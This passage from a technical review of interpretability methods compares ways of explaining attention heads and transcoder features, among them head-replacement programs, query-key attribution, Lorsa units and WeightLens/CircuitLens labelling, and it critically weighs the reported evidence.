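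The first measure is perplexity on TinyStories. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for the next token. The paper's headline figure is a 16 percent increase, such as from 10 to 11.6, when 25 percent of the heads are replaced. That would be 36 heads in GPT-2, 176 in TinyLlama and 168 in Llama-3.2-3B. The abstract presents 16 percent as the average over these three models.

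For comparison, the researchers replaced heads with a fixed positional pattern. In TinyLlama, replacing only 5 percent of the heads this way raised perplexity by more than 1,000 percent, so the programs do better than a crude substitute. Across pairs of heads and programs, a higher IoU also predicted a smaller rise in perplexity, with a rank correlation stronger than 0.9 in every model.

The second measure is accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks: HellaSwag, PIQA, SciQ, ARC-Easy, Social IQA and COPA. They cover science questions and everyday reasoning about objects, people and causes, so they test the programs on text very different from the simple stories the explainer used to write them. The researchers report no significant loss of accuracy in any of the four models with up to 30 to 40 percent of the heads replaced. Some models improved slightly when only a few heads were replaced.

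From this, the paper concludes that its method "can almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30 to 40 percent of heads. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because earlier work showed that many heads can be removed from a transformer with little loss. If a model can do without a head, almost any replacement will leave its answers intact. The researchers themselves suggest that the small improvements may resemble the effect of pruning. The fixed positional pattern is not a strict enough comparison to rule this out, because it can harm the model by forcing heads to attend to the wrong tokens.

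Switching the same heads off would be a stricter comparison. If a model did as well without those heads as it does with programs in their place, the programs would contribute little to the result.

### Good averages and rare cases

A program makes a definite prediction for every token, so in principle a single sentence can prove it wrong. In practice these programs are approximations, and nobody has set the IoU below which a program counts as refuted. An average can also hide the cases that matter most. If a head attends to the first token for 95 tokens out of 100 and performs its main function on the other five, a program that always attends to the first token would score 0.95 / 1.05, or about 0.90, and miss that function entirely. The researchers acknowledge that many heads in Llama-3.2-3B attend mostly to the first token but occasionally do something else.

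How the evidence is selected may make this worse. In a 100-token passage, a GPT-2 head has 5,050 attention weights, and 2.5 percent of them is about 126. The imagined head's attention to the first token could take up 95 of those places, leaving the explainer little evidence of anything else the head does.

The exceptions can be narrow, as a head in a commercial model shows. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for viewing attention heads and uses it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One early head was already known to help compute the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to a previous one. On ordinary text, it also connects the pieces of long words and years that the tokenizer has split. For example, the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".

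The obvious program for the last behaviour would make any three-digit token attend to a "1" just before it. All the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at fit that rule. But when they tried one year after another in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The rule is therefore wrong for only the last 13 of the 1,000 years from 1000 to 1999, which would barely lower its average score. Even leaving years out of the program altogether might hardly lower its score on children's stories, where such years are probably rare.

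It is easier to search systematically for exceptions with a program than with a sentence. A researcher can run the program and the head on every year, list the disagreements, and add the missing condition to the code. By contrast, Luger and colleagues suspected that a head that helps select answers to multiple-choice questions had one general function, but they could not state that function precisely enough to check it against all their examples.

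A head with several jobs needs more than one rule. One function in the 2025 programs by Hayes and colleagues combines several patterns in a weighted sum. But it fits the weights to the head's real attention on the given sentence, so it describes a pattern the researcher has already seen and does not predict a new one.

### What the head copies, and why it attends

A program that perfectly reproduced a head's attention pattern would still describe only half of the head. The replacement test overwrites the attention pattern but leaves the output-value part in place, so the original model still does all the copying. If the model's answers stay the same, the program has supplied suitable positions to attend to, but the test provides no evidence about what the head copies from them.

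One of the heads in *HeadVis* attends according to rhyme. In a poem, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", and its output promotes another line break. A program with access to a pronunciation dictionary might reproduce that attention pattern exactly, but it would fit just as well if the head copied the sound of the rhyme instead of the line break. Elhelo and Geva's labels come from the output-value weights alone, so they don't describe where a head attends.

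A program takes the text as input, while a head takes the residual stream, which already contains the results of earlier layers. This limits how short the program can be. The text determines everything the model does, so for any head there is a program that reproduces it exactly, but that program might have to repeat much of the model's earlier computation.

Luger and colleagues found a head for which this matters. They tested it on 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one city that did not belong. In 98 percent of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. A short program with a table of cities could reproduce that. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, however, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a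 Zambian nonprofit and written Zambia features at "a", and the later head was responding to those features. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. To predict that, a program would need data on which features were active at "a", which a list of tokens and attention weights does not include.

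## How can an attribution graph show why a head attended where it did?

An attribution graph lists the features active at each token, information that a program reading only text lacks. But the standard graph holds attention fixed, so it doesn't use these features to explain where heads attend. Researchers can address this with query-key attribution, which splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, or with sparse replacement layers, which break attention into thousands of small units that can appear as nodes in the graph. Both methods can give reasons why a head attended where it did, but the evidence covers few models and prompts, and people still do most of the interpreting.

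### What frozen attention hides

According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), freezing attention makes the direct effects between nodes exact but leaves out features' effects on attention patterns. A feature that matters mainly because it draws attention to its position may therefore have only weak edges, and pruning may remove it. The acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" may be an example, since the word "National" had little influence on "DAG" in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly through attention.

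A standard attribution graph doesn't show why heads attended where they did, which for some prompts is the main thing we want to know. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The standard graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first mention to the output "Sally". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, point out that this edge is not a useful explanation, because the question is why the model attended to "Sally" and not to another word. The edge also sums the contributions of all the heads that carried the signal, so it doesn't show which heads were involved.

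Graphs of this kind are still in use; for example, the grouping method in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* starts from them. Swapping features while letting attention change can show that a group of features matters, but not whether it matters by directing attention.

### Splitting an attention score into feature pairs

A head computes a score for each pair of positions and then turns the scores into attention weights. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the residual stream at either position when the other is held fixed. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, the score is therefore a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes this as

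score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *z*ᵢ *z*ⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ + bias terms, where *s*ᵢⱼ = (**q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ) / √*d*

Here *z*ᵢ is the activity of feature *i* at the attending position, and *z*ⱼ is the activity of feature *j* at the position that may receive attention. Passing the two features' decoder vectors through the head's query and key weights, respectively, gives the vectors **q**ᵢ and **k**ⱼ, each of dimension *d*. The factor *s*ᵢⱼ depends only on the weights, so it is the same on every prompt. Kamath and colleagues' version also has terms for the part of the residual stream that the features do not reproduce.

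In one of their examples the aunt is called Mary Sue, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has to produce "Sue" after the second "Mary". Two kinds of feature pair raised the attention from "Mary" to "Sue" independently of each other. With invented numbers, the calculation could look like this:

| Feature at "Mary" | Feature at "Sue" | *z*ᵢ × *z*ⱼ × *s*ᵢⱼ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | token after "Mary" | 2 × 3 × 0.5 | 3.0 |
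| name of an aunt or uncle | name of an aunt or uncle | 1 × 2 × 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the other two combinations contribute nothing and the bias terms add 0.2, the score is 4.0.

The attention weight also depends on the scores at other positions. The head raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. With one competing position whose score is 2, "Sue" receives 88 percent of the attention. Without the first feature pair, its score would drop to 1 and its share to 27 percent. If the competing score were 6 instead of 2, "Sue" would receive only 12 percent, even with the same table.

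The bias terms can also matter. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) divides an attention score into four parts, depending on whether each of the two positions contributes its average or what is specific to it. The part that combines the average attending position with a specific earlier token shows which tokens the head favours regardless of where it attends from, a preference that a list of feature pairs alone would omit. Kamath and colleagues found such a preference in the Mary Sue example, where the heads generally tended to attend to names.

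### Finding the heads behind an edge

To use these scores in a graph, a researcher needs to know which heads carried each edge. That is hard to compute in a transcoder graph because two features may be many layers apart, and at each layer the signal can go through any head or none. With 12 heads per layer, five layers allow 13⁵, or 371,293, routes.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between features in neighbouring layers. A signal then passes through at most one head per edge. They call each head's contribution to an edge its head loading:

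head loading = *a*ₛ × *a*ₜ × *p* × (**d**ₜ · OV**d**ₛ)

The source and target features have activities *a*ₛ and *a*ₜ and decoder vectors **d**ₛ and **d**ₜ. The attention weight between their positions is *p*, and OV is the head's output-value matrix. With this design, the graph is no longer linear where a signal passes through an MLP layer, so those edges may be valid only for the prompt under study.

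### What the case studies found

In the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt" attended to it partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had already attended from the first "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it and marked "Sally" as a name that follows "Aunt". This is the induction pattern that GPT-4 struggled to describe from prompts alone.

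As a test, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the key-side input of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to change roughly 3 to 10 percent of the heads for this effect. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

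The researchers also gave the model a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" ("small"). Features for "opposite" at the attending position helped direct the heads that turned "small" into "large". When they suppressed those features, the model began to answer with "petit" or its French synonyms.

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the colour in the question is red. In the graphs, features at "banana" fed a "plausible properties" feature for yellow and a "discordant statements" feature for red. The edges ran through different heads in the two cases, and nothing about the "banana" features themselves explained the difference. The researchers call some of these heads concordance heads, which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others discordance heads, which do so when they clash. The pair yellow and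 banana raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while red and banana had the opposite effect. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

The researchers expected the model to recall a banana's colour and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that. The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. For these sums, a feature for numbers five apart interacted with the feature for "5", and again there were no clear signs that the model had first computed the total.

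As with the Dallas graph, the changed answers are the best evidence, because steering a feature necessarily changes any attention score that includes it. But these answers come from a few chosen prompts in one commercial model, and Kamath and colleagues don't report how often the method works on prompts in general.

The paper describes several limits of this method. The contributions explain the score for one position, but how much a head attends there also depends on the scores for other positions. The method computes both positive and negative contributions at every position, but a person has to search for the important cases in which a feature turns attention away. The paper's examples also ignore word order, which can matter when a passage mentions two aunts and the head needs to prefer the more recent one. Many models add position information inside the attention layer, where features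 of the residual stream do not capture it. Finally, error nodes can hide earlier steps. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the heads attended to the option with "correct answer" features, but error nodes hid much of how the model had computed those features.

### Replacing attention with smaller units

Query-key attribution keeps the original heads, many of which have several functions. Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, instead replaces each attention layer with a much larger set of simpler units. The team trained Lorsa layers to predict the output of the original layers in Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia, about 6,000 units per layer replace 12 heads, with 64 active at each token. In Llama, about 32,000 units per layer replace 32 heads, with 128 active at each token.

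Each unit writes to the residual stream in a single direction, so it has one activity value per token, as a feature does. At position *i*, this value is

activity = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

where *A*ᵢⱼ is the unit's attention from position *i* to position *j*, and *v*ⱼ measures how much of what the unit copies is present at *j*. The individual terms show which earlier tokens the activity came from.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* gives an example from Llama with the prompt "36+62=". Three units carry information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. 36 is the only number that fits all three. Three other units identify 62 in the same way.

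Groups of 64 units in Pythia and 128 in Llama share query-key weights, so the units in a group attend to the same places and differ only in what they copy. The researchers wanted each unit to have a simpler, independent query-key part, but the replacement performed much worse when they made those parts smaller. Representing a reason for attending may therefore require several dimensions.

A Lorsa unit may also attend for different reasons than the original heads, since Lorsa is trained only to match the layer's output. In one comparison, Lorsa layers left about 11 percent of the variance unexplained when they could learn their own query-key weights and 12.4 percent when they had to keep the original ones, so the learned weights contain something that the originals do not. An explanation of why a unit attends therefore applies first to the replacement layer, and researchers still have to test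 it on the original model.

To test whether the units were interpretable, the team had GPT-4o label each unit from eight passages, then use the label to predict the unit's values on four strongly activating passages and four random ones. Some labels described when a unit was active, and others described what it attended from and to. The team compared Lorsa units with sparse autoencoder features for attention outputs in Pythia-160M, using samples of 100. Across 24 comparisons, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and significantly lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. The researchers call this parity. The result is evidence that Lorsa units are about as easy to label as sparse autoencoder features in one very small model, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that they are equally easy. Scores for both fell in deeper layers.

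### Graphs with attention as nodes

When Lindsey and colleagues wrote their joint review, no one had reproduced attention-aware graphs on open models. In February 2026, according to the page for its public software library, *Llamascopium*, OpenMOSS introduced "complete replacement models", which combine Lorsa units with transcoders. Two months later, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia users could generate the corresponding graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

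These graphs show attention units as triangles alongside the round transcoder features. Selecting a triangle shows the passages that activate it and the earlier tokens that contributed. The page also lists the features that most influenced where it attended, both individually and in pairs. A step that was previously hidden inside an edge is now a node that users can inspect, label or group.

It is unclear how much of the computation these graphs explain. Neither Lin and colleagues' announcement nor Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* gives completeness, replacement or interpretability scores for the Qwen graphs. Kamath and colleagues had tried a similar replacement for attention layers but set it aside because errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated.

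### How many things need a label

Explaining one head's attention on one prompt involves features at two positions. Ameisen and colleagues report about 100 active transcoder features per token, so a single head has about 10,000 possible feature pairs across two positions. Most will contribute little, so researchers sort the pairs by contribution and read the largest. Adding up each feature's contributions over all its partners reduces the list to 200 entries, but the reader can no longer see which features matched.

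A useful description of a feature pair has to include the head and the direction of the effect, as well as correct labels for both features. In the example above, "yellow" and "banana" are adequate labels, but the pair raises attention scores in one set of heads and lowers them in another.

Some researchers reduce the problem by changing the model or the method. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. Across ten pruned graphs, it took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 percent of the attribution than in ordinary GPT-2. However, the explanations apply to the retrained model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* instead looks for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend, using a single run and no replacement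 model. This avoids the list of feature pairs, but the signals then need to be described.

No published pipeline appears to write and test labels for query-key feature pairs automatically. Kamath and colleagues' software shows the two features' existing labels side by side, and a person works out what the match means. Cho and colleagues' method labels a head's query and key directions automatically, but one direction at a time. The closest thing to a test for pairs was built for Lorsa units. GPT-4o uses a unit's label to predict how much each earlier token contributed to the unit's activity at a marked token. Those contributions depend on both where the unit attends and what it copies, so a good score would not show that the label correctly explains why the unit attends there.

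## How can a feature be explained by its connections to other features?

Automatic labelling is more advanced for connections between features than for the feature pairs that direct attention. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) describes two methods. WeightLens labels a feature from fixed weights, partly by using the labels of earlier features that feed into it. CircuitLens finds which tokens, heads and earlier features activated the feature in each of a set of example texts. On average, both can produce labels that identify a feature's triggers more clearly than ordinary labels do. But WeightLens can label only a minority of features in two of the three models tested, and some large weights between features are meaningless.

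### Why one feature can borrow another's label

In an attribution graph, the direct edge between two features at the same token is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by a weight *w*. This weight is **d** · **e**, the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. Because *w* is the same on every prompt, researchers can compute it for every pair of features without running the model. If *w* is unusually large, the earlier feature strongly increases the later one's input whenever it is active, so whatever activates the earlier feature is a reasonable guess at what activates the later one.

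Dunefsky and colleagues use Polish surnames to explain why it is useful to have connection weights that are the same for every prompt. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one prompt. From that prompt alone, a researcher can't tell whether Polish surnames always activate the later feature, or whether English surnames would too. The weights at least show how strongly the features for Polish and English surnames are each connected to the later feature.

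The same calculation works for tokens if the token's embedding replaces **d**. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". All of them come from European surnames, so a reader can guess a label from the list without any example text.

A large *w* doesn't guarantee that the later feature will switch on, because other inputs may keep that feature below its threshold. Also, *w* doesn't include whatever attention brings from other tokens.

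### How WeightLens builds a label

Golimblevskaia and colleagues make two assumptions. A weight indicates a real connection only if it is far larger than the others, and a token belongs in a feature's label only if it activates the feature without any context. They measure "far larger" with a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a value exceeds the mean. Their procedure runs from the earliest layer to the last and has three steps for each feature:

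1. Compare the feature's encoder vector with every token embedding, and keep the tokens that exceed a z-score of 4 in GPT-2 Small, or 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Compare its decoder vector with the output tokens in the same way to list what it promotes.
2. Compute *w* for all features in earlier layers and keep those with a z-score above 3. Add the tokens in their labels to the list of candidates.
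3. Run each candidate through the model as a single token. Keep the ones that activate the feature, and reduce different forms of a word to one.

The result is a list of words, and producing it requires neither a dataset nor an explainer. The promoted tokens are optional because step 3 cannot test them.

The threshold in step 2 is loose for so many features. If the weights followed a normal distribution, about one in 740 would exceed a z-score of 3. The Gemma transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer, so a feature in layer 20 would have more than 400 such connections by chance. Step 3 therefore has to remove many wrong candidates.

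An invented example shows how it does this. A feature T in layer 2 switches on when its inputs add up to more than 2. Two features in layer 1 have outlying weights to T. One has the label "river, stream" and a weight of 0.8, and the other has the label "question" and a weight of 0.7. T inherits all three words as candidates, and each one then goes through the model alone:

| Token | Input from the labelled feature | All other inputs | Total | Result |
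|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.7 | kept |
| stream | 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 | kept |
| question | 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 | −1.0 | 1.1 | dropped |

The word "question" also activates other features that suppress T, so T stays off. T's label becomes "river, stream", and a feature in layer 3 can inherit only those two words from T. Without the check, "question" would also pass to later layers, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that such noise would quickly build up.

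Inheritance helped explain a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that activates on forms of "all". The tokens with the strongest direct weights to this feature were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. But it had a very strong connection from a feature in layer 18 whose strongest tokens were "All", "all" and "ALL". This connection also appeared in an attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all", where the layer 18 feature was the second-largest contributor to the layer 20 feature.

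The check can also remove correct candidates. Neuronpedia labels one layer-3 feature "snippets of python code using matplotlib", a library for drawing charts. WeightLens found that the token "receptor" activates this feature, and that a feature for "plots" and "plotted" is strongly connected to it. But neither word activates the feature on its own, so WeightLens drops both. The remaining label is accurate for "receptor" but omits the plotting code.

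Step 3 tests whether a token activates T, not whether the connection that supplied the token is real. If "river" activated T through another route, it would pass even if that connection were noise. A validated label is therefore good evidence of what can activate a feature, but weaker evidence of which earlier features are responsible.

### Which features WeightLens can label

WeightLens produced a validated label for 58.8 percent of the features tested in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was high in early layers, fell in middle layers and partly recovered in later ones. Layer 12 of Gemma had few validated features because most of its features respond only to very specific contexts. Layer 21 had more, including features that link a word to its usual continuation, such as "apologize" to "for".

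GPT-2 showed no such dip in the middle layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that the way Gemma and Llama encode word order inside attention causes the dip, but the three models differ in many other ways.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* reports a similar dip for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, again from weights alone. On average, 24 and 26 percent of features, respectively, promoted a coherent group of output tokens. These percentages depend on cut-offs the researchers set at the median of one layer, so the similar pattern across layers matters more than the similar totals.

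The same researchers tested promoted tokens causally, which WeightLens does not do. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they switched off features with coherent promoted tokens and measured how much the logit of each feature's top token changed. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar features without coherent promoted tokens. A coherent list of promoted tokens can therefore describe a real effect, at least on the prompts that activate the feature most strongly.

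### How CircuitLens uses the causes of an activation

Most features in Gemma and Llama have no single token that works as a label, so an explanation has to include context. An ordinary explainer sees passages with the active tokens highlighted, but those tokens may not be what made the feature active. CircuitLens looks for the causes before the explainer writes anything:

1. Collect 100 examples from the feature's full range of activity.
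2. In each example, compute how much every earlier token contributed through every attention head. Keep the outliers and mask all other text except the active tokens.
3. Optionally, let the model continue the text by up to 15 tokens and mark the new tokens that the feature helped to produce.
4. Record which earlier features and heads contributed to each example, and cluster the examples that share contributors.
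5. Have the explainer label each cluster separately from the masked text, then merge the labels into one sentence of fewer than 30 words.

For step 1, Golimblevskaia and colleagues divide the activity range into 20 bins and weight each example by 1/*n*^0.9, where *n* is the number of examples in its bin. A bin with 10,000 examples is then only about twice as likely to supply a sample as a bin with 10, so the many weak activations don't crowd out the rare strong ones.

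The contribution in step 2 is calculated like a graph edge through an attention head, but it starts from the whole residual stream at the earlier token instead of a single feature.

The output step can change the label completely. One feature in layer 21 of Gemma activates on words such as "on" and on certain verbs, which seem to have little in common. A label based only on these words would miss the feature's main effect, which is to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". For example, after "conducted on", the model continues with "the basis of".

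For the clustering, CircuitLens measures the overlap between two examples with Jaccard similarity:

J = (contributors the examples share) / (all distinct contributors to either)

Suppose one example has contributions from a feature for joints, a feature for arms and a head that reads the previous token. Another has contributions from the same joint feature and head, and from a feature for the word "our". The examples share two of four distinct contributors, so J is 0.5. The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, forms a group wherever enough examples are close together and leaves isolated examples out. It doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance. The paper's appendix names a related algorithm, HDBSCAN, for the same step.

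This clustering separated three uses of another feature in layer 21, related to anatomy, dashes and medical abbreviations. In the anatomy cluster, the feature was often active on words such as "and", "our" and "the", and it was hard to tell from these what the feature represented. But the features contributing to it included ones for arms and joints, and it promoted the names of body parts. For example, the model wrote "knee" after "flexion in".

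Finer clusters can be less clear than coarser ones. One setting split a colour feature into one cluster of white clothes and another of green or black bags and boxes, and left white flowers and a grey mouse ungrouped. A looser setting put everything in one cluster, which the researchers found clearer. Neuronpedia's ordinary label, "words describing colors or materials", already covered that cluster. Someone has to choose the setting. Features averaged 4.5 clusters in layer 7 and 1.05 in layer 0.

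CircuitLens also takes a lot of computing time. Golimblevskaia and colleagues estimate eight hours on one A100 graphics processor for every 1,000 features, or 20 hours if the analysis includes 15 output tokens. At those rates, analyzing the roughly 420,000 transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B would take about 3,400 hours, or 8,500 with outputs.

### How well the labels score

To score the labels, the researchers used a language model as the judge and four measures, each with a maximum of 1:

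- Clarity measures whether a language model can use the label to write new texts that activate the feature more strongly than ordinary text does.
- Responsiveness measures whether the feature is more active on existing texts that match the label than on random texts.
- Purity measures whether the feature is active only on texts that match the label, or on other texts as well.
- Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activity makes the labelled concept more or less common in the model's output.

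They used about 250 features per layer for WeightLens and compared both methods with two sets of ordinary labels. One set came from Neuronpedia. For the other, an explainer saw 15 passages that strongly activated the feature, drawn from 2.3 billion tokens of text. The table gives the average over the ten Gemma-2-2B layers for which Golimblevskaia and colleagues report scores:

| Experiment | Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
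|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| WeightLens | Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| WeightLens | Strongest passages | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| CircuitLens | CircuitLens, 24 million tokens | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| CircuitLens | The same, plus WeightLens | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| CircuitLens | CircuitLens, 2.3 billion tokens | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
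| CircuitLens | Neuronpedia | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| CircuitLens | Strongest passages | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

The ordinary labels score differently in the two experiments, probably because the sets of features differ, so rows are comparable only within one experiment.

In all ten layers, WeightLens had the highest clarity but lower purity than both sets of ordinary labels. The gap in purity was widest in layer 10, where WeightLens scored 0.29 and the ordinary labels about 0.55. Its purity may be lower because, as in the plotting example, a list of words can name real triggers but omit other contexts in which the feature is active.

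WeightLens also has the advantage of skipping difficult features, because it doesn't label a feature that has no validated token. Ordinary labels score worse on those features too. In its abstract, *Circuit Insights* (ICLR 2026) claims to match or exceed existing methods only on features that don't depend on context.

Adding promoted tokens to the WeightLens labels lowered average clarity from 0.63 to 0.56. Promoted tokens can still be informative, since they improved the labels in Lin's "say 8" and "cities" examples. But clarity tests only what activates a feature, and a judge given a label with output words may write texts full of words that don't activate the feature.

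CircuitLens did best when it used the same 2.3 billion tokens as the strongest-passage labels. Its average clarity was then 0.62, compared with 0.43 for those labels, so masking and clustering probably helped. Its other gains were smaller, and its purity in the last three layers tested was no better than that of the ordinary labels.

With only 24 million tokens, CircuitLens matched the strongest-passage labels on clarity but did much worse on responsiveness and purity. The researchers call the CircuitLens labels competitive, but the averages support this only for clarity. The amount of text may not explain all of the difference, because the small run sampled the full range of activity while the large run used only the strongest examples.

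Faithfulness was close to zero for every method and did not exceed 0.15 in any layer. The researchers think this is because several transcoder features do similar work, so changing one rarely changes the output much. The scores therefore give little reason to prefer one method's explanation of how a feature affects the output over another's. None of the four measures tests the connections, so a label could score well even if CircuitLens had misidentified which earlier features activate the feature.

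### Large weights without a function

The main objection to reading connections from weights is interference. A residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has features, so the directions of unrelated features overlap and the weight between them is rarely zero. Ameisen and colleagues point out that two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together, and such a weight has no effect on real text. In their 18-layer model, many of the largest weights of a "say a game name" feature connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

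To correct for this, they multiply each weight by a measure of how active the two features are together in a dataset. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA = *w* × E[*a*ₛ*a*ₜ] / E[*a*ₜ]

Here *a*ₛ and *a*ₜ are the activities of the source and target features, and E is the average over the dataset. A simpler version, expected residual attribution (ERA), multiplies *w* by the average of *a*ₛ, counting *a*ₛ as zero wherever the target is inactive.

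If two features have a weight of 0.9 between them but are never active together, their TWERA is zero. Another pair has a weight of only 0.3. Over 100 tokens, its source and target are active together on one token, with activities of 3 and 2, and the target is active alone on another, with an activity of 2. The average product of the two activities is 0.06 and the target's average activity is 0.04, so TWERA is 0.3 × (0.06 / 0.04) = 0.45, which ranks this pair above the first despite its smaller weight.

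For the game feature, ranking by TWERA kept another "say a game name" feature and one for Ultimate frisbee, and removed many unrelated ones. But TWERA depends on the dataset. If the target in the second pair were active by itself on five tokens instead of one, TWERA would fall from 0.45 to 0.15 with no change to the model.

Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small weights received high TWERA values, so the correction changes which connections look important as well as filtering out noise. TWERA also handles inhibition poorly, because when one feature successfully suppresses another, the second is inactive and the connection isn't counted. As an alternative, the researchers looked only at features active on a narrow set of prompts, such as simple additions. Most of the connections between those features made sense, but they describe only that kind of prompt.

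Golimblevskaia and colleagues avoided TWERA because it depends on the dataset. They rely instead on large weights and the single-token check, so it matters how well a weight's size indicates whether it has a function.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied interference weights in small artificial networks. When they trained the same simple network from two random starting points, the useful weights were positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complex network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could cleanly separate them. They describe these results as very preliminary.

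Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same overlap in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Useful and harmful weights occurred at every size. For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output token promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, and this weight made predictions worse whenever it affected them. Size was sometimes a good guide to usefulness, though. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text promoted Chinese punctuation and the first bytes of Chinese characters.

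Turner and colleagues also ranked the weights by their estimated effect on the model's output. They regard ERA and TWERA as rough substitutes for this estimate. Removing the least effective 70 percent of weights barely harmed the model's predictions. But nearly half the weights in a random sample of all weights helped on average, which would mean that a one-layer model has tens of millions of useful weights.

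The token that gives a feature its correct label can also have only a small direct weight. One feature in this model activates on line breaks in blocks of code, but the direct weight from the line-break token is only weakly positive. The feature gets its main input through attention to the surrounding code, while strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it inactive elsewhere. A rule that selects tokens with large positive weights would miss "line break", so the single-token check could not recover it. CircuitLens is better suited to this kind of feature because it starts from text on which the feature is active and traces the input that arrived through attention.

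## Can features be grouped by what they do in the computation?

CircuitLens traces what activates a single feature, but it doesn't determine which features in a graph belong together. ADAG, which researchers at Stanford University and the research lab Transluce released in April 2026, groups units that respond to the same parts of the prompt and push the output in the same direction. Language models then describe each group. The units are MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, and most of the experiments use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. On questions about state capitals, a few groups strongly affect the answer, mostly in the way their labels suggest. On prompts that draw out harmful medical advice, some groups have very large effects, but their labels poorly predict the direction of those effects.

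### Building the graph from neurons

Neurons are the model's own units, so a graph of neurons needs no error nodes. The usual objection is that most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a circuit might need far too many neurons.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. When they left about 200 neurons unchanged and set all the others to their average activity, the model still preferred the correct verb form almost as strongly as before. When they instead set only those 200 neurons to their averages, the preference nearly disappeared. The test used simple sentences built from templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars", so other tasks may need more neurons.

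To trace a prompt, the researchers freeze attention and normalisation, as in a transcoder graph, and also freeze part of the calculation inside each neuron. A neuron's attribution is its activity multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activity.

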